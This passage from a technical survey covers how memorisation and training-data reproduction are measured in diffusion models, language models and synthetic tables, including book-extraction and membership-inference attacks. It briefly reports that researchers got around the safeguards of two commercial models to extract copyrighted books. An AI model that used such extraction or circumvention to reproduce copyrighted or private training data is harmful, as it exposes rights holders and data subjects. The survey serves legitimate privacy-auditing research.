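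Each p-value depends on the share of controls that score at least as high as the candidate, as in Cooper and colleagues' test for text. Because they were testing many images, Majhi and Bagchi limited the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of mistakes among the images that the test identifies as memorised. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, works as follows:

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the $m$ candidate images.
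2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(m)}$.
3. Choose a limit $q$ for the false-discovery rate, and find the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{qk}{m}.$$

4. Identify the $k$ images with the smallest p-values as memorised, or none if no rank meets the condition.

With $m=61$ and $q=0.05$, identifying 36 images requires the 36th smallest p-value to be at most about 0.030. This guarantee applies to the group and would allow roughly two mistakes among the 36 on average. It does not mean that any particular image has a 95% chance of being memorised.

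The number of controls limits how small a p-value can be. With 61 controls, the smallest possible value is 1/62, or about 0.016, so the procedure must identify at least 20 images or none. Majhi and Bagchi certified 32 images with 61 controls and 36 with 300 controls, each with 12 outputs. When they treated some controls as candidates and tested them against the rest, the audit made a false discovery in 0.01% of 20,000 random divisions.

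Treating outputs from many captions as independent outputs from one caption would have been misleading. Outputs from the same caption tend to be similarly close to its image, so their median distance varies more between captions than the median of a random mixture does. The standard deviation of these medians was 0.050 for real captions and 0.016 for the mixture. Judged against the mixture, 47 of the 61 images would have passed, but the test would not have had a valid error rate.

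A medical image or a licensed photograph can cause harm even if it appears in fewer than half of the outputs, and a median largely ignores these rarer copies. Majhi and Bagchi therefore also tested the highest similarity for each image against the highest similarities for the controls. A maximum tends to rise with the number of outputs, so they used 12 outputs for every image and control, or all available outputs for images with fewer. This calibrated maximum identified about 46 of the 61 images. MemBench's creators had verified all 61, so the model may copy the remaining images too rarely or too loosely for this test to detect.

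### Two verdicts on the same mitigations

MemBench's own rule flags an image if any output has an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to it. Without mitigation, the rule flagged 39 of the 61 images and the median audit certified 36, with 30 in common. Despite these similar totals, the two methods lead to very different conclusions about attempts to reduce copying.

Majhi and Bagchi tested four such methods, one of them at two strengths. Two add random tokens or numbers to the prompt. Another adjusts the prompt's embedding before generation to weaken the prompt's initial influence. The last directs more of the model's attention to the marker that opens the prompt, and so less to the words that trigger copying. Majhi and Bagchi also generated new control images for each method under the same conditions.

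| Mitigation | Images certified by the median audit | Images flagged by the 0.5 rule | Outputs above 0.5 (of 1,811) | Pixel-level copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 39 | 447 | 39 |
| Random tokens | 11 | 22 | 171 | 3 |
| Random numbers | 10 | 22 | 181 | 3 |
| Adjusted embedding | 0 | 21 | 73 | 0 |
| Adjusted embedding, stronger | 0 | 9 | 21 | 0 |
| Redirected attention | 6 | 17 | 114 | 1 |

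Adjusting the embedding at the weaker setting removes a little under half of the memorised images by the fixed rule, but all of them by the median audit. The number of outputs above 0.5 falls by 84%, from 447 to 73, which helps to explain the difference. The model now only occasionally copies many images that it used to copy frequently, and these occasional copies are enough for the rule to flag an image but not enough to raise its median.

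The remaining 73 close outputs are probably not mostly coincidences. Among the 2,365 control outputs without mitigation, one had a similarity above 0.5 to its own image. At that rate, 1,811 outputs would include about one such match. The median similarity fell for all 36 certified images under every method, so the mitigation does reduce copying. But the occasional copies matter more to a developer who needs to prevent a particular image from ever appearing. That developer would ideally have a calibrated maximum for the mitigated outputs too.

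### Copied templates in Stable Diffusion 2

All these tests compare an output with the image paired with its prompt. This fails when a model copies a template, meaning a composition that many training images share with small variations. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, calls such outputs "template verbatims". They occur even in models trained on deduplicated data. Detecting them requires finding related training images and masking the parts that vary.

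Majhi and Bagchi examined 197 prompts that Webster had found to trigger copying in Stable Diffusion 2. They matched the prompts by caption to 164 different training images, mostly product photographs of flooring, and generated eight images per prompt. The audit of individual images certified none of the 164. The outputs' median similarity to their matched images was 0.030, lower than the 0.058 for the controls.

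Of the 1,576 outputs, 1,184 (75%) had an SSCD similarity above 0.5 to at least one of the 164 images, but only 40 were that similar to the image matched to their prompt. One group of 65 images showed the same room with different floors, so a prompt for one floor could produce the room with another. In those cases the model had copied the room, but the audit compared the output with the wrong version of it.

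When Majhi and Bagchi instead compared each output with all 164 images and kept the highest similarity, the test selected 189 of the 197 prompts. These prompts had a median score of 0.72, while the controls had a median of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.16. The error rate is less certain here because the control captions were not specifically about flooring. A new picture of a floor might resemble some flooring photograph more than a control would, even without copying.

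The original DCR avoids the mismatch because it compares each output with the whole training set. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories (2026)* describes a similar approach for Stable Diffusion v1.4, scoring each output by its highest similarity to any of 500 known memorised images. A larger reference set makes a coincidental match more likely, so an evaluator should compare the controls with the same full set. Even then, SSCD might miss a template if the copied part is small. *TACO (2026)* calls this local memorisation, where a copied region can be hidden in an otherwise new image, and tries to locate that region rather than give the whole image a single score.

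## Choosing a distance for text

Copied regions are harder to handle in text than in images because text has no natural unit. A record is a row in a table or a picture in a photo collection. But a language model trains on documents ranging from a one-line comment to a whole book, and its output may copy a single sentence. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to look for the closest document, paragraph or sentence, as well as how to measure closeness.

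### Four distances and one sentence

The simplest measure is exact substring match, the length of the longest run of consecutive words or tokens that two texts share. Edit distance, usually Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other.

An n-gram is a run of $n$ words or tokens. The n-gram overlap of an output $x$ with $m$ words is the share of its n-grams that occur anywhere in the training set $T$:

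$$\frac{1}{m-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-n+1}\mathbf{1}\{x_i\dots x_{i+n-1}\text{ occurs in }T\}.$$

Embedding distance is often one minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings $u$ and $v$ of two texts $a$ and $b$:

$$d(a,b)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Suppose that the training data contain this invented sentence: "The ferry left the island before dawn with eleven passengers and a crate of stolen violins." A model might produce any of the following:

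- **Copied:** The ferry left the island before dawn with eleven passengers and a crate of stolen violins.
- **Lightly edited:** The ferry left the harbour before dawn with twelve passengers and a crate of stolen violins.
- **Paraphrased:** Eleven travellers and some stolen violins sailed away while it was still dark.
- **New, on a similar topic:** The ferry reached the mainland after midnight with forty tourists and a lorry full of cheese.

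| Output | Longest shared run | Edit distance in words | 3-gram overlap | Embedding similarity (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 16 words | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| Lightly edited | 7 words | 2 | 57% | Close to 1 |
| Paraphrased | 2 words | 16 | 0% | High |
| New, similar topic | 2 words | 10 | 0% | Fairly high |

The last column gives only rough expectations, because the values depend on the network.

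Substituting two words barely changes the edit distance, but it breaks the 16-word run into pieces of four, three and seven words. The n-gram overlap depends heavily on $n$. For the lightly edited sentence, it is 57% for runs of three words, 25% for five, 10% for seven and zero for ten.

The paraphrase has an edit distance of 16 from the original, the largest possible for two sentences of these lengths. The sentence about cheese is nearer, at 10, because it has the same structure as the original and shares words such as "the", "with" and "and". Any cut-off high enough to catch the paraphrase would therefore also flag the sentence about cheese, which copies nothing.

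An embedding would probably place the paraphrase closer to the original than the sentence about cheese. But embedding networks learn to place texts with similar meanings close together, whatever the reason for the similarity. If two reporters independently described the theft of the violins, their sentences could be as close as the original and its paraphrase. Embeddings are therefore better for finding possible copies than for showing that one text came from another.

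Some edit distances overstate the difference between two texts when words shift position, just as pixel distances do when an image shifts. Hamming distance, for example, counts the positions at which two texts of equal length differ. If a model copies a 16-word text but inserts "old" before "ferry" and drops the last word, 15 of the 16 positions differ, although the Levenshtein distance is only 2.

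### A copied sentence in a long document

Comparing whole documents dilutes a copied passage. If a 500-word output copies the 16-word ferry sentence from a 500-word article and is otherwise new, only 14 of the output's 498 three-word runs, or 2.8%, come from that sentence. If no other words line up, the edit distance is 484 out of a possible 500 when the sentence opens both texts, and 500 when it opens one and closes the other, the same as if the model had copied nothing. An embedding of the whole output would mostly reflect the other 484 words.

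The usual solution is to compare short windows. If $W_\ell(o)$ is the set of all runs of $\ell$ tokens in an output $o$, and $W_\ell(T)$ is the same for the training set, the distance to the closest record becomes

$$\mathrm{DCR}_\ell(o,T)=\min_{w\in W_\ell(o),\;v\in W_\ell(T)}d(w,v).$$

Comparing windows of 50 tokens removes the effect of the rest of the document, but an output of 1,000 tokens has 951 such windows, and any of them could match by coincidence. Longer outputs will tend to have smaller distances for this reason alone, so held-out texts should be the same length as the outputs they are compared with.

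Computation also limits the choice of distance. A training set of 33.6 billion tokens, which is small by current standards, has nearly as many windows. Software can look up exact runs quickly in an index, but searching for the smallest edit distance is much slower. This is probably one reason exact n-gram searches are common, even though they miss lightly edited copies.

### Text that many documents share

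Ordinary documents share many phrases. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, calculated the 7-gram overlap between held-out documents and the training set of the Pile, a large public text collection. The Pile's creators had already removed held-out documents that also appeared in the training set.

| Source of the held-out documents | Average 7-gram overlap with the training set |
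|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.5% |
| ArXiv (research papers) | 39.3% |
| PubMed Central (medical papers) | 41.0% |
| FreeLaw (legal texts) | 62.3% |
| DM Mathematics (maths problems) | 72.8% |
| GitHub (computer code) | 76.9% |

No model produced these documents, so memorisation cannot explain the overlap. By this measure, a synthetic medical paper that shares 40% of its seven-word runs with the training data is about as original as a real one. The same figure would be more surprising for an encyclopaedia article, so the baseline has to come from the same kind of text as the synthetic output.

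*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful way to sort the matches into recitation of highly duplicated text, reconstruction of inherently predictable text, and recollection of text that is neither. Only reconstruction is clearly a false alarm in a test for reproduction. When a model lists the months of the year or continues a numbered list, its output may match thousands of documents even if the model has stored none of them.

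*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gave models 50 tokens of a training text and checked whether they reproduced the next 50. Models of every size recited a standard software licence notice. In another text, the smallest model reproduced a typing error and larger ones tried to correct it. An exact-match test would count the correction as a failure to copy, although the larger models may have memorised the text just as well.

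Quotations can make a model seem to have memorised a book it never saw. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The model could reproduce passages from only four small areas of the book, which contained widely repeated quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. It had probably memorised the quotations rather than the book.

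Longer runs produce fewer coincidental matches but miss edited copies. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) compares every run of ten tokens in its synthetic notes with 63,142 real ones. In a baseline of 162 notes that a model wrote without example notes in its prompt, none of the 10,419 distinct runs matched. This suggests that coincidental ten-token matches are rare in this kind of data. The study interprets its overlap audits as evidence against both memorisation and "paraphrase-level copying", but exact matching is too weak to support the second conclusion. In the ferry sentence, changing two words removed every ten-word match.

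### What models complete after the text is gone

The deletion and retraining experiment by Liu and colleagues tests the opposite assumption, that a text with no match in the training data cannot have come from it. The models had about 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters and were trained on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. When tested on the opening 50 tokens of every training document, the smallest model completed 76,648 passages and the largest 175,813. Liu and colleagues then deleted every 50-token window of the training data that shared a run of $n$ tokens with any of these passages, for $n$ = 50, 20, 10 or 5.

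As described earlier, completions dropped from up to 40% with $n=50$ to about 1% with $n=5$. But the $n=5$ rule, the strictest, deleted about 31% of all the training text, compared with 0.05% for exact copies and 1.6% for runs of ten. Sharing a common five-token phrase with a passage was enough for a window to be removed, so much of the deleted text probably had little else in common with the passages.

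Many passages that survived exact deletion came from website templates. One page about the history of a surname differs from the next mainly in the surname, so deleting one leaves hundreds of near-copies. The lack of an exact match is misleading for these passages, because the model learned the wording from its training data. A search that allowed for small edits would have found the source.

An exact match can occur without memorisation. Some web pages give the title of a slide presentation and then repeat it at the start of a transcript. When the prompt contains the title, a model can produce the next 25 tokens by copying them from the prompt, even if it has never seen the page. The output then has a distance of 0 from the training passage.

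Near-duplicates can also reinforce one another. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) inserted ten versions of an artificial passage into a model's training data, then tested whether an attacker could tell that the passage had been used. With ten exact copies, the attack's average AUC was 0.90. Replacing four tokens in the altered versions reduced it only to 0.87. Even when about a third of the tokens differed, the AUC was 0.68, higher than the 0.59 for a single exact copy. These figures measure membership leakage, not reproduction, but they suggest that counting exact copies underestimates how often a model has in effect seen a text.

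Liu and colleagues also tried to produce this effect deliberately. Replacing random tokens worked even on a small model. They also fine-tuned models on short fragments of a text surrounded by random tokens, and on versions with random capital letters. Fragments of 25 tokens mostly failed. Random capitals generally worked, because they change the tokens almost completely while leaving the words readable. Comparing tokens would then show little overlap with the original, but converting everything to lower case first would reveal an exact copy. Preparing the text in this way can matter as much as the choice of distance.

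Cooper and colleagues reject the conclusion that this makes extraction unreliable evidence of memorisation, because they do not count a text as unseen if the training data contains near-duplicates of it. Their objection seems right for long, unpredictable passages, for which Liu and colleagues' own search found near-duplicates every time. But it does not justify a test that searches only for exact n-grams, which is the definition Liu and colleagues set out to criticise.

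### Prompting with the beginning of a passage

Waiting for a model to copy something by chance is inefficient, as the earlier calculation for rare outputs showed, so researchers usually prompt the model with the beginning of a known training passage. The standard test measures the distance to that single record. Researchers provide 50 tokens of the passage, let the model choose the most likely token at each step, and compare the next 50 tokens with the original.

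The probabilistic version measures how often the model would produce the passage over repeated samples. If the prompt is $p$ and the rest of the passage consists of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_{50}$, the probability of an exact copy is

$$P(y\mid p)=\prod_{t=1}^{50}P(y_t\mid p,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

An evaluator who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate in one pass, without sampling, how likely the model is to produce a given continuation. Even if the model gives every correct token in a 50-token continuation a probability of 90%, it will produce the whole continuation only about once in 200 attempts.

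*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard test can miss memorised text. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the most likely continuation from the model Llama 1 13B differed slightly from the book, so the test would report no extraction. Yet the model would produce the exact text in about 14% of samples, and one of three nearly identical versions in about 36%.

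Allowing small edits also raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages for OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. Estimating the probability of a near-copy by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The study's method instead follows the most promising continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of those close to the original. The total is a guaranteed lower bound, and computing it takes about as much computation as 20 samples.

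A high completion rate does not prove memorisation, because the prompt may reveal the answer. For example, Cooper and colleagues asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in that data. It repeated 70.1% of the first group and 70.6% of the second. A test on training passages alone would have found about 2,100 exact matches, but these are not evidence of memorisation because the model repeated the other passages just as often.

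The length of the passage also matters, as the earlier test of OLMo 2 32B with ten-token Wikipedia endings showed. With 50-token endings, the model completed 0.74% of the training passages, and the estimated false-positive rate was 0.04%. That rate came from a single control passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data. Cooper and colleagues also found more memorisation with longer endings when they used the model's probabilities and corrected for false positives. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they estimated that the model had memorised at least 2.64% of the 50-token endings, compared with 1.06% of the ten-token ones.

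### Measurements on books

Average extraction rates can hide extensive copying of individual works. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* tested 14 models on 200 books. It moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters, prompted each model with the first half of the window, and counted the second half as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating it.

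Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. Passages that the model would complete at least half of the time covered 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but only 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. The model had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection that contained all three books, so an evaluator who sampled this way could easily conclude that it memorises very little.

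The test had few obvious false alarms. In *Great Big Beautiful Life*, a novel published after the model's training, only the copyright notice and popular quotations passed the 0.1% threshold. No other passage had a probability above one in a quadrillion. The threshold is therefore very cautious, and the model may have memorised far more than it can readily reproduce.

Cooper and colleagues measured this gap for *The Da Vinci Code* by comparing it with a later Dan Brown book. Passages to which Llama 3.1 70B assigned a higher probability than to anything new in the later book covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But passages that the model would almost certainly reproduce exactly within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3%, or 18.7% allowing for up to five token edits. A distance test on outputs could realistically find only this smaller part, and only if the evaluator prompted the model with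 the right passages. Finding the rest would require access to the model's probabilities.

Outsiders often cannot calculate a distance to the training set because they have no access to it. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 leading models and found that the developers of only four had released their training data under open licences. For other models, an evaluator can still compare outputs with particular texts that the developer probably used. This can reveal copying from those texts, but finding none does not rule out copying from the rest of the training data.

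Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this for four commercial models available in 2025 in *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and then repeatedly asked for more. This worked directly on two of the models, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of the other two.

The outputs could run to tens of thousands of words, so even a nearly perfect copy would fail a test of exact equality. Ahmed and colleagues instead measured how much of the book appeared in long matching blocks:

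1. Find runs of words that occur in both the book and the output, in the same order.
2. Join neighbouring runs with gaps of at most two words, and discard blocks with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. Join the remaining blocks across gaps of at most ten words, and discard those with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. Add up the matching words and divide by the length of the book.

Both joining steps also require the gaps in the two texts to be about equally long. Joining helps with the lightly edited ferry sentence, which has only short exact runs. The gaps between them are one word long, so the runs would join into a single block of 14 matching words. That block would still be too short to count. The minimum length helps exclude coincidental matches, but it also means the measure would miss a single copied sentence.

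For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the measure was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so these figures cannot be used to rank them. Most of the experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% or less, even though Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that another model was known to have memorised. The results are strong evidence that a suitable text distance can identify copying without access to the training data. They do not show how often these models copy in ordinary use.

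### Pooling short matches

Much shorter matches can produce equally striking numbers. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* fine-tuned three commercial models and reported that they could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026) argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that the method behind this figure is invalid. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* generated 100 outputs for each excerpt of a book and counted a word of the book as covered if it belonged to a run of five or more words that appeared in any output. An output could match text anywhere in the book, so a single output containing "two cups on the table" would cover every occurrence of that phrase.

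The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. If a summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a walk down to the marsh, a capable model might well write "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" without having seen the book. The paper removed five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but this would not catch words from the prompt that the model had rearranged.

Some of the paper's results suggest that the measure responds to more than memorisation. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no output shared more than 20 consecutive words with its excerpt. For *The Handmaid's Tale*, fine-tuning GPT-4o on artificial stories raised coverage from 6.3% to 19.4%, while the longest run of shared words stayed at 18.

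Cooper accepts that the paper also found genuine copies, the longest about 460 words. The dispute is about how much the short matches add. Running the same procedure on books published after training would help settle this, because any coverage of those books could only come from predictable phrases, quotations or the prompt. Without that comparison, the coverage figures cannot establish whether memorisation is high or low.

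### Distance tests on synthetic text

*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of DCR on synthetic text. The researchers randomly split a set of private documents into a training part and a held-out part, generate synthetic text from the training part, and search that text for rare details from both. The details can be runs of words, whole documents represented by embeddings, or personal information such as phone numbers. They call a match with a held-out person a phantom, because the generator never received that person's data.

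In a set of financial documents, phantoms made up 271 of the 763 matches with personal information, or about 36%. Even an exact match with a rare name or number is therefore weaker evidence of copying than it seems. Amin and colleagues test whether training documents produce more matches than would be expected from held-out documents, allowing for one person's document producing several matches at once. This approach is close to relabelling, and it supports using text distances as long as the evaluator compares both training and held-out documents.

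Searching only for rare details excludes licences and other common text, which would otherwise dominate the matches. A search for memorisation would need to include these frequently repeated passages, just as it would need to include duplicated rows in a table.

Unlike most table generators, a language model may have trained on much of the web before a company fine-tunes it on private documents. If some of the held-out documents were also on the web, the model may reproduce them from its earlier training, and the test will count these copies as phantoms. The comparison is still fair, because a random split exposes both halves equally to the earlier training. It can show whether fine-tuning on the private documents added to what the model reproduces, but not that the model has memorised nothing.

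Other audits measure in the opposite direction, from a training record to the outputs. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes an attack that inserts artificial records, called canaries, into the training data and scores each one by its average similarity to the $k$ most similar synthetic texts, using either shared words or embeddings. With $k=1$, this is DCR with the roles of the two datasets reversed. The best attack on synthetic text in *The Canary's Echo* (2025) is instead based on a simple model of word pairs trained on the synthetic text. That attack can succeed even when no output contains a long run of copied text, so it measures membership leakage rather than reproduction.

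## Distance as one part of a stronger test

An evaluator can judge outputs by distance alone, for example by declaring that 0.2 away from the training data is far enough. An evaluator can also use distance in a test with known error rates, which requires knowing how often such a distance would occur if the generator had not trained on the record, and how often the test would detect training if it had. The expert panel's advice against stand-alone similarity metrics does not cover this second use.

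### A score for one record

To test a single record, the evaluator measures from that record to the outputs. If $G$ is the set of generated records, the membership score of a record $x$ is

$$s(x)=-\min_{g\in G}d(x,g).$$

The score is the negative distance from $x$ to the nearest generated record, so closer outputs give higher scores. The evaluator claims that $x$ was in the training set if the score exceeds a threshold. To find out how often such claims are wrong, the evaluator needs outputs from generators trained on $x$ and from similar generators trained without it.

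Suppose $x$ is a 70-year-old in a table of ages. Four generators trained on this record produce nearest ages 0, 1, 2 and 6 years away. Four generators not trained on it produce nearest ages 3, 4, 8 and 9 years away. A cut-off of 2.5 years identifies three of the first four generators and wrongly flags none of the others. A cut-off of 5 years identifies the same three but also flags two of the others. In 14 of the 16 pairs with one generator from each group, the generator trained on $x$ has the smaller distance, so the AUC is 0.875. A distance of 2 years would mean little without the second group for comparison. Because that group has only four generators, the false-positive rate is still very uncertain.

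*Categorical Prior Lock-in* (2026) uses distance in both ways. It reports a ratio of average distances, in which values below 1 mean that synthetic records lie closer to real records than real records lie to one another. It separately uses $s(x)$ as an attack and reports the AUC. *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data* (Wang, Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) divides a low percentile of the distances from training records to synthetic ones by the same percentile for held-out records, and interprets a ratio below 1 as overfitting. This comparison is sensible, but a ratio of 0.97 could easily be due to chance, and the ratio gives no error rate.

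*Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) converts a record's distance into the probability that it was in the training set. It fits one smooth curve to the distances of known training records and another to those of records outside the training set. If half of the candidates are training records, and the first curve is three times as high as the second at a given distance, a candidate at that distance has a 75% chance of being a training record.

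A failed attack is informative only if the attack could have succeeded. *CoRTeC* (2026) checks this for a nearest-neighbour attack with a positive control that runs the attack on real training rows in place of synthetic ones. The study also gives a 95% confidence interval for the attack's AUC.

### The distance score against query-based attacks

Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, compared the distance score with a stronger attack on six implementations of table generators claimed to be differentially private. In its simplest form, differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ limits any attack's true-positive rate to $e^\varepsilon$ times its false-positive rate. With $\varepsilon=1$, an attack with a false-positive rate of 1% can identify at most 2.7% of true cases. An attack that exceeds this limit shows that the implementation does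 not provide the claimed privacy.

The stronger attack is query-based and works much like the shadow-model attack described earlier. A classifier learns from stand-in generators which counts of matching synthetic records indicate that the target was in the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced membership inference against machine-learning models, including classifiers trained by Google's and Amazon's commercial services.

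For each experiment, Annamalai and colleagues trained 10,000 generators, some with the target record and some without it. They used 6,000 to train the query-based classifier, 2,000 to choose a threshold and 2,000 to measure errors. The distance score needs no classifier, but it still needs the 4,000 generators used for the threshold and the error measurements. Most of the computation needed to establish an error rate therefore goes into retraining generators, and calculating distances adds very little.

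They then converted the errors into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. If $\bar\alpha$ and $\bar\beta$ are the upper confidence limits on the false-positive and false-negative rates, the bound is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{emp}}=\max\left\{\ln\frac{1-\bar\alpha}{\bar\beta},\;\ln\frac{1-\bar\beta}{\bar\alpha},\;0\right\}.$$

Even a perfect attack gives a finite bound. If it makes no mistakes on 1,000 generators of each kind, the upper limit on each error rate is about 0.37% and the bound is about 5.6.

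Across 24 experiments, the query-based attack found violations in 16 and the distance score in only seven. In the nine experiments where only the query-based attack found violations, it had an AUC of at least 0.95, while the distance score's was about 0.5. The nearest synthetic record was about as far from the target whether or not the generator had trained on the target. Annamalai and colleagues traced these violations to software that took its list of possible values from the private data, which allows the same kind of leak as the "Holland-Netherlands" case.

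This is strong evidence against using the distance score to detect membership leakage, but much weaker evidence about reproduction, because a single rare value is not a copy of a record. Generators designed for differential privacy also add noise to limit the effect of each record, so they are unlikely to produce near-copies.

### The n-gram coverage attack

The distance score is more useful for a language model if the evaluator can prompt it with part of the record. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, developed an attack of this kind that needs only the model's text output:

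1. Give the model the first half of the candidate text and ask it to continue.
2. Sample 50 completions (100 for books), with a length limit equal to that of the missing half.
3. For each completion, calculate its coverage, which is the share of the missing half that lies in sufficiently long runs of words also found in the completion.
4. Keep the highest coverage, and claim that the text was in the training data if it exceeds a threshold.

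Keeping the highest coverage means finding the completion closest to the original, so this is the same kind of score as $s(x)$. In the previous section's example, the missing half after "The ferry left the island before dawn with" is "eleven passengers and a crate of stolen violins". The completion "twelve passengers and a crate of stolen apples" shares a run of six words with it. If runs of three or more words count, the coverage is 6/8, or 75%.

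Hallinan and colleagues tested the attack on several collections, with very different results.

| Collection | Texts presumed or known to be in the training data | Comparison texts | AUC of coverage across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| BookMIA | Well-known books | Books published after 2023 | 0.84–0.91 |
| WikiMIA-24 | Wikipedia articles from before 2017 | Articles from after March 2024 | 0.59–0.84 |
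| WikiMIA 2024 Hard | Old versions of Wikipedia summaries | New versions of the same summaries | 0.55–0.64 |
| The Pile | Training texts | Held-out texts from the same source | 0.53–0.54 |

The first two collections compare older texts with newer ones, so a model might do better on the older texts because its training data covered their subjects more fully. For GPT-4, the AUC fell from 0.84 on WikiMIA-24 to 0.57 on the harder version. The difference in subject coverage probably explains part of this drop. But on the harder version, a model that has memorised the old summary may also complete some of the new one correctly, which would make the attack look worse than it is.

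The Pile gives the cleanest comparison because its training and held-out texts come from the same distribution. A training text scored higher than a held-out one in only 53% or 54% of pairs. Attacks that used the models' token probabilities did little better, with AUCs of 0.53 to 0.62, so the weak result isn't specific to text overlap. Most training texts may leave too little trace for any of these methods to detect.

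An AUC near 0.5 does not rule out a few clear copies among thousands of texts. The attack is best suited to finding such copies, since it keeps the closest completion and improves as the number of completions grows. A high score would still have to be compared with scores for matched unseen texts.

Hallinan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that newer models such as GPT-4o resist the attack better. GPT-4o had a lower AUC than the GPT-3.5 models on the harder Wikipedia test, but a much higher one on WikiMIA-24.

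### ReMIA

*ReMIA* replaces the many shadow models with two training runs. Instead of asking whether a record was in the training set, it asks which of two training sets the record came from:

1. Split the real records at random into two equal groups. Both training sets may also include a shared set of other records.
2. Train the generator separately on each training set and produce a synthetic dataset from each.
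3. Train a classifier to tell the two synthetic datasets apart.
4. Apply the classifier to the real records in the two groups, and measure how well it identifies each record's group.

If the synthetic data contain nothing specific to their training records, the AUC in the last step should be about 0.5. The classifier trains until its AUC on the synthetic data reaches 0.99. This overfitting is deliberate because small differences between the synthetic datasets may reflect differences between the two groups of real records.

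The savings are large. In *ReMIA*, shadow-model attacks took about 865 of the 882 hours of computing reported for the experiments.

| Method | Generator runs | Extra real data, relative to the training set | Other computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCR | 1 | 1 times | Under 0.2 seconds |
| ReMIA | 2 | 1 times | 8–23 seconds |
| Shadow models | 1,200 per target record | 20–74 times | 16 seconds to over an hour |

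ReMIA detected a risk in 24 of 33 combinations of table and generator, compared with three for DCR. Detection required a score above 50% in every repetition. With four repetitions, a score that varied randomly around 50% would meet this rule about one time in 16, or about twice in 33 combinations. Chance therefore cannot account for most of ReMIA's detections. Because the split is random, an evaluator could also get an exact p-value by relabelling the two groups and recalculating the AUC.

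ReMIA is a poor substitute for shadow models when only a few records are at risk. It averages over all the target records, so a large leak about one person hardly changes the result. For CTGAN trained on Californian housing data, the shadow-model attack on an outlier had an AUC of 0.87, while ReMIA scored 0.51. Across all combinations, ReMIA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with attacks on a typical record but only 0.17 with attacks on an outlier.

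The same design could use distance instead of a classifier. For each real record, an evaluator would check which of the two synthetic datasets contains the record closest to it. Crowded regions would be crowded in both datasets, so the comparison should remove much of the local density effect that makes ordinary DCR hard to interpret. *ReMIA* did not test this version, which would probably detect near-copies better than subtler leaks.

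### Randomly inserted test records

Canaries are artificial or set-aside records that an auditor inserts into the training data to see whether the model retains them. In the simplest design, the auditor prepares 1,000 canaries, flips a coin for each, and inserts it if the coin lands heads. The others serve as the comparison group.

Random insertion avoids the problems with held-out data described earlier. Because a coin flip alone is used to choose which canaries go into the training data, the included and excluded canaries cannot differ systematically in date, style or difficulty. If the canaries are also unlike anything else in the data, the model cannot have learned them from another document.

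The coin flips also provide a known error rate. Suppose an auditor guesses whether the model was trained on each of the 100 canaries with the clearest scores, and abstains on the rest. If the model's behaviour does not depend on which canaries it received, each guess has a 50% chance of being right, and at least 65 guesses would be correct about 0.2% of the time. This holds for any score, including distance to the nearest output. A poor score makes the test less likely to detect memorisation but doesn't make false alarms more common.

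Auditors used to insert one canary at a time and retrain the model, often far more than 100 times. Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines, in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, recommend a newer method by Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski that tests many canaries in a single training run. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a later variant in which the auditor splits the canaries into small sets, the model trains on one from each set, and the auditor guesses which one.

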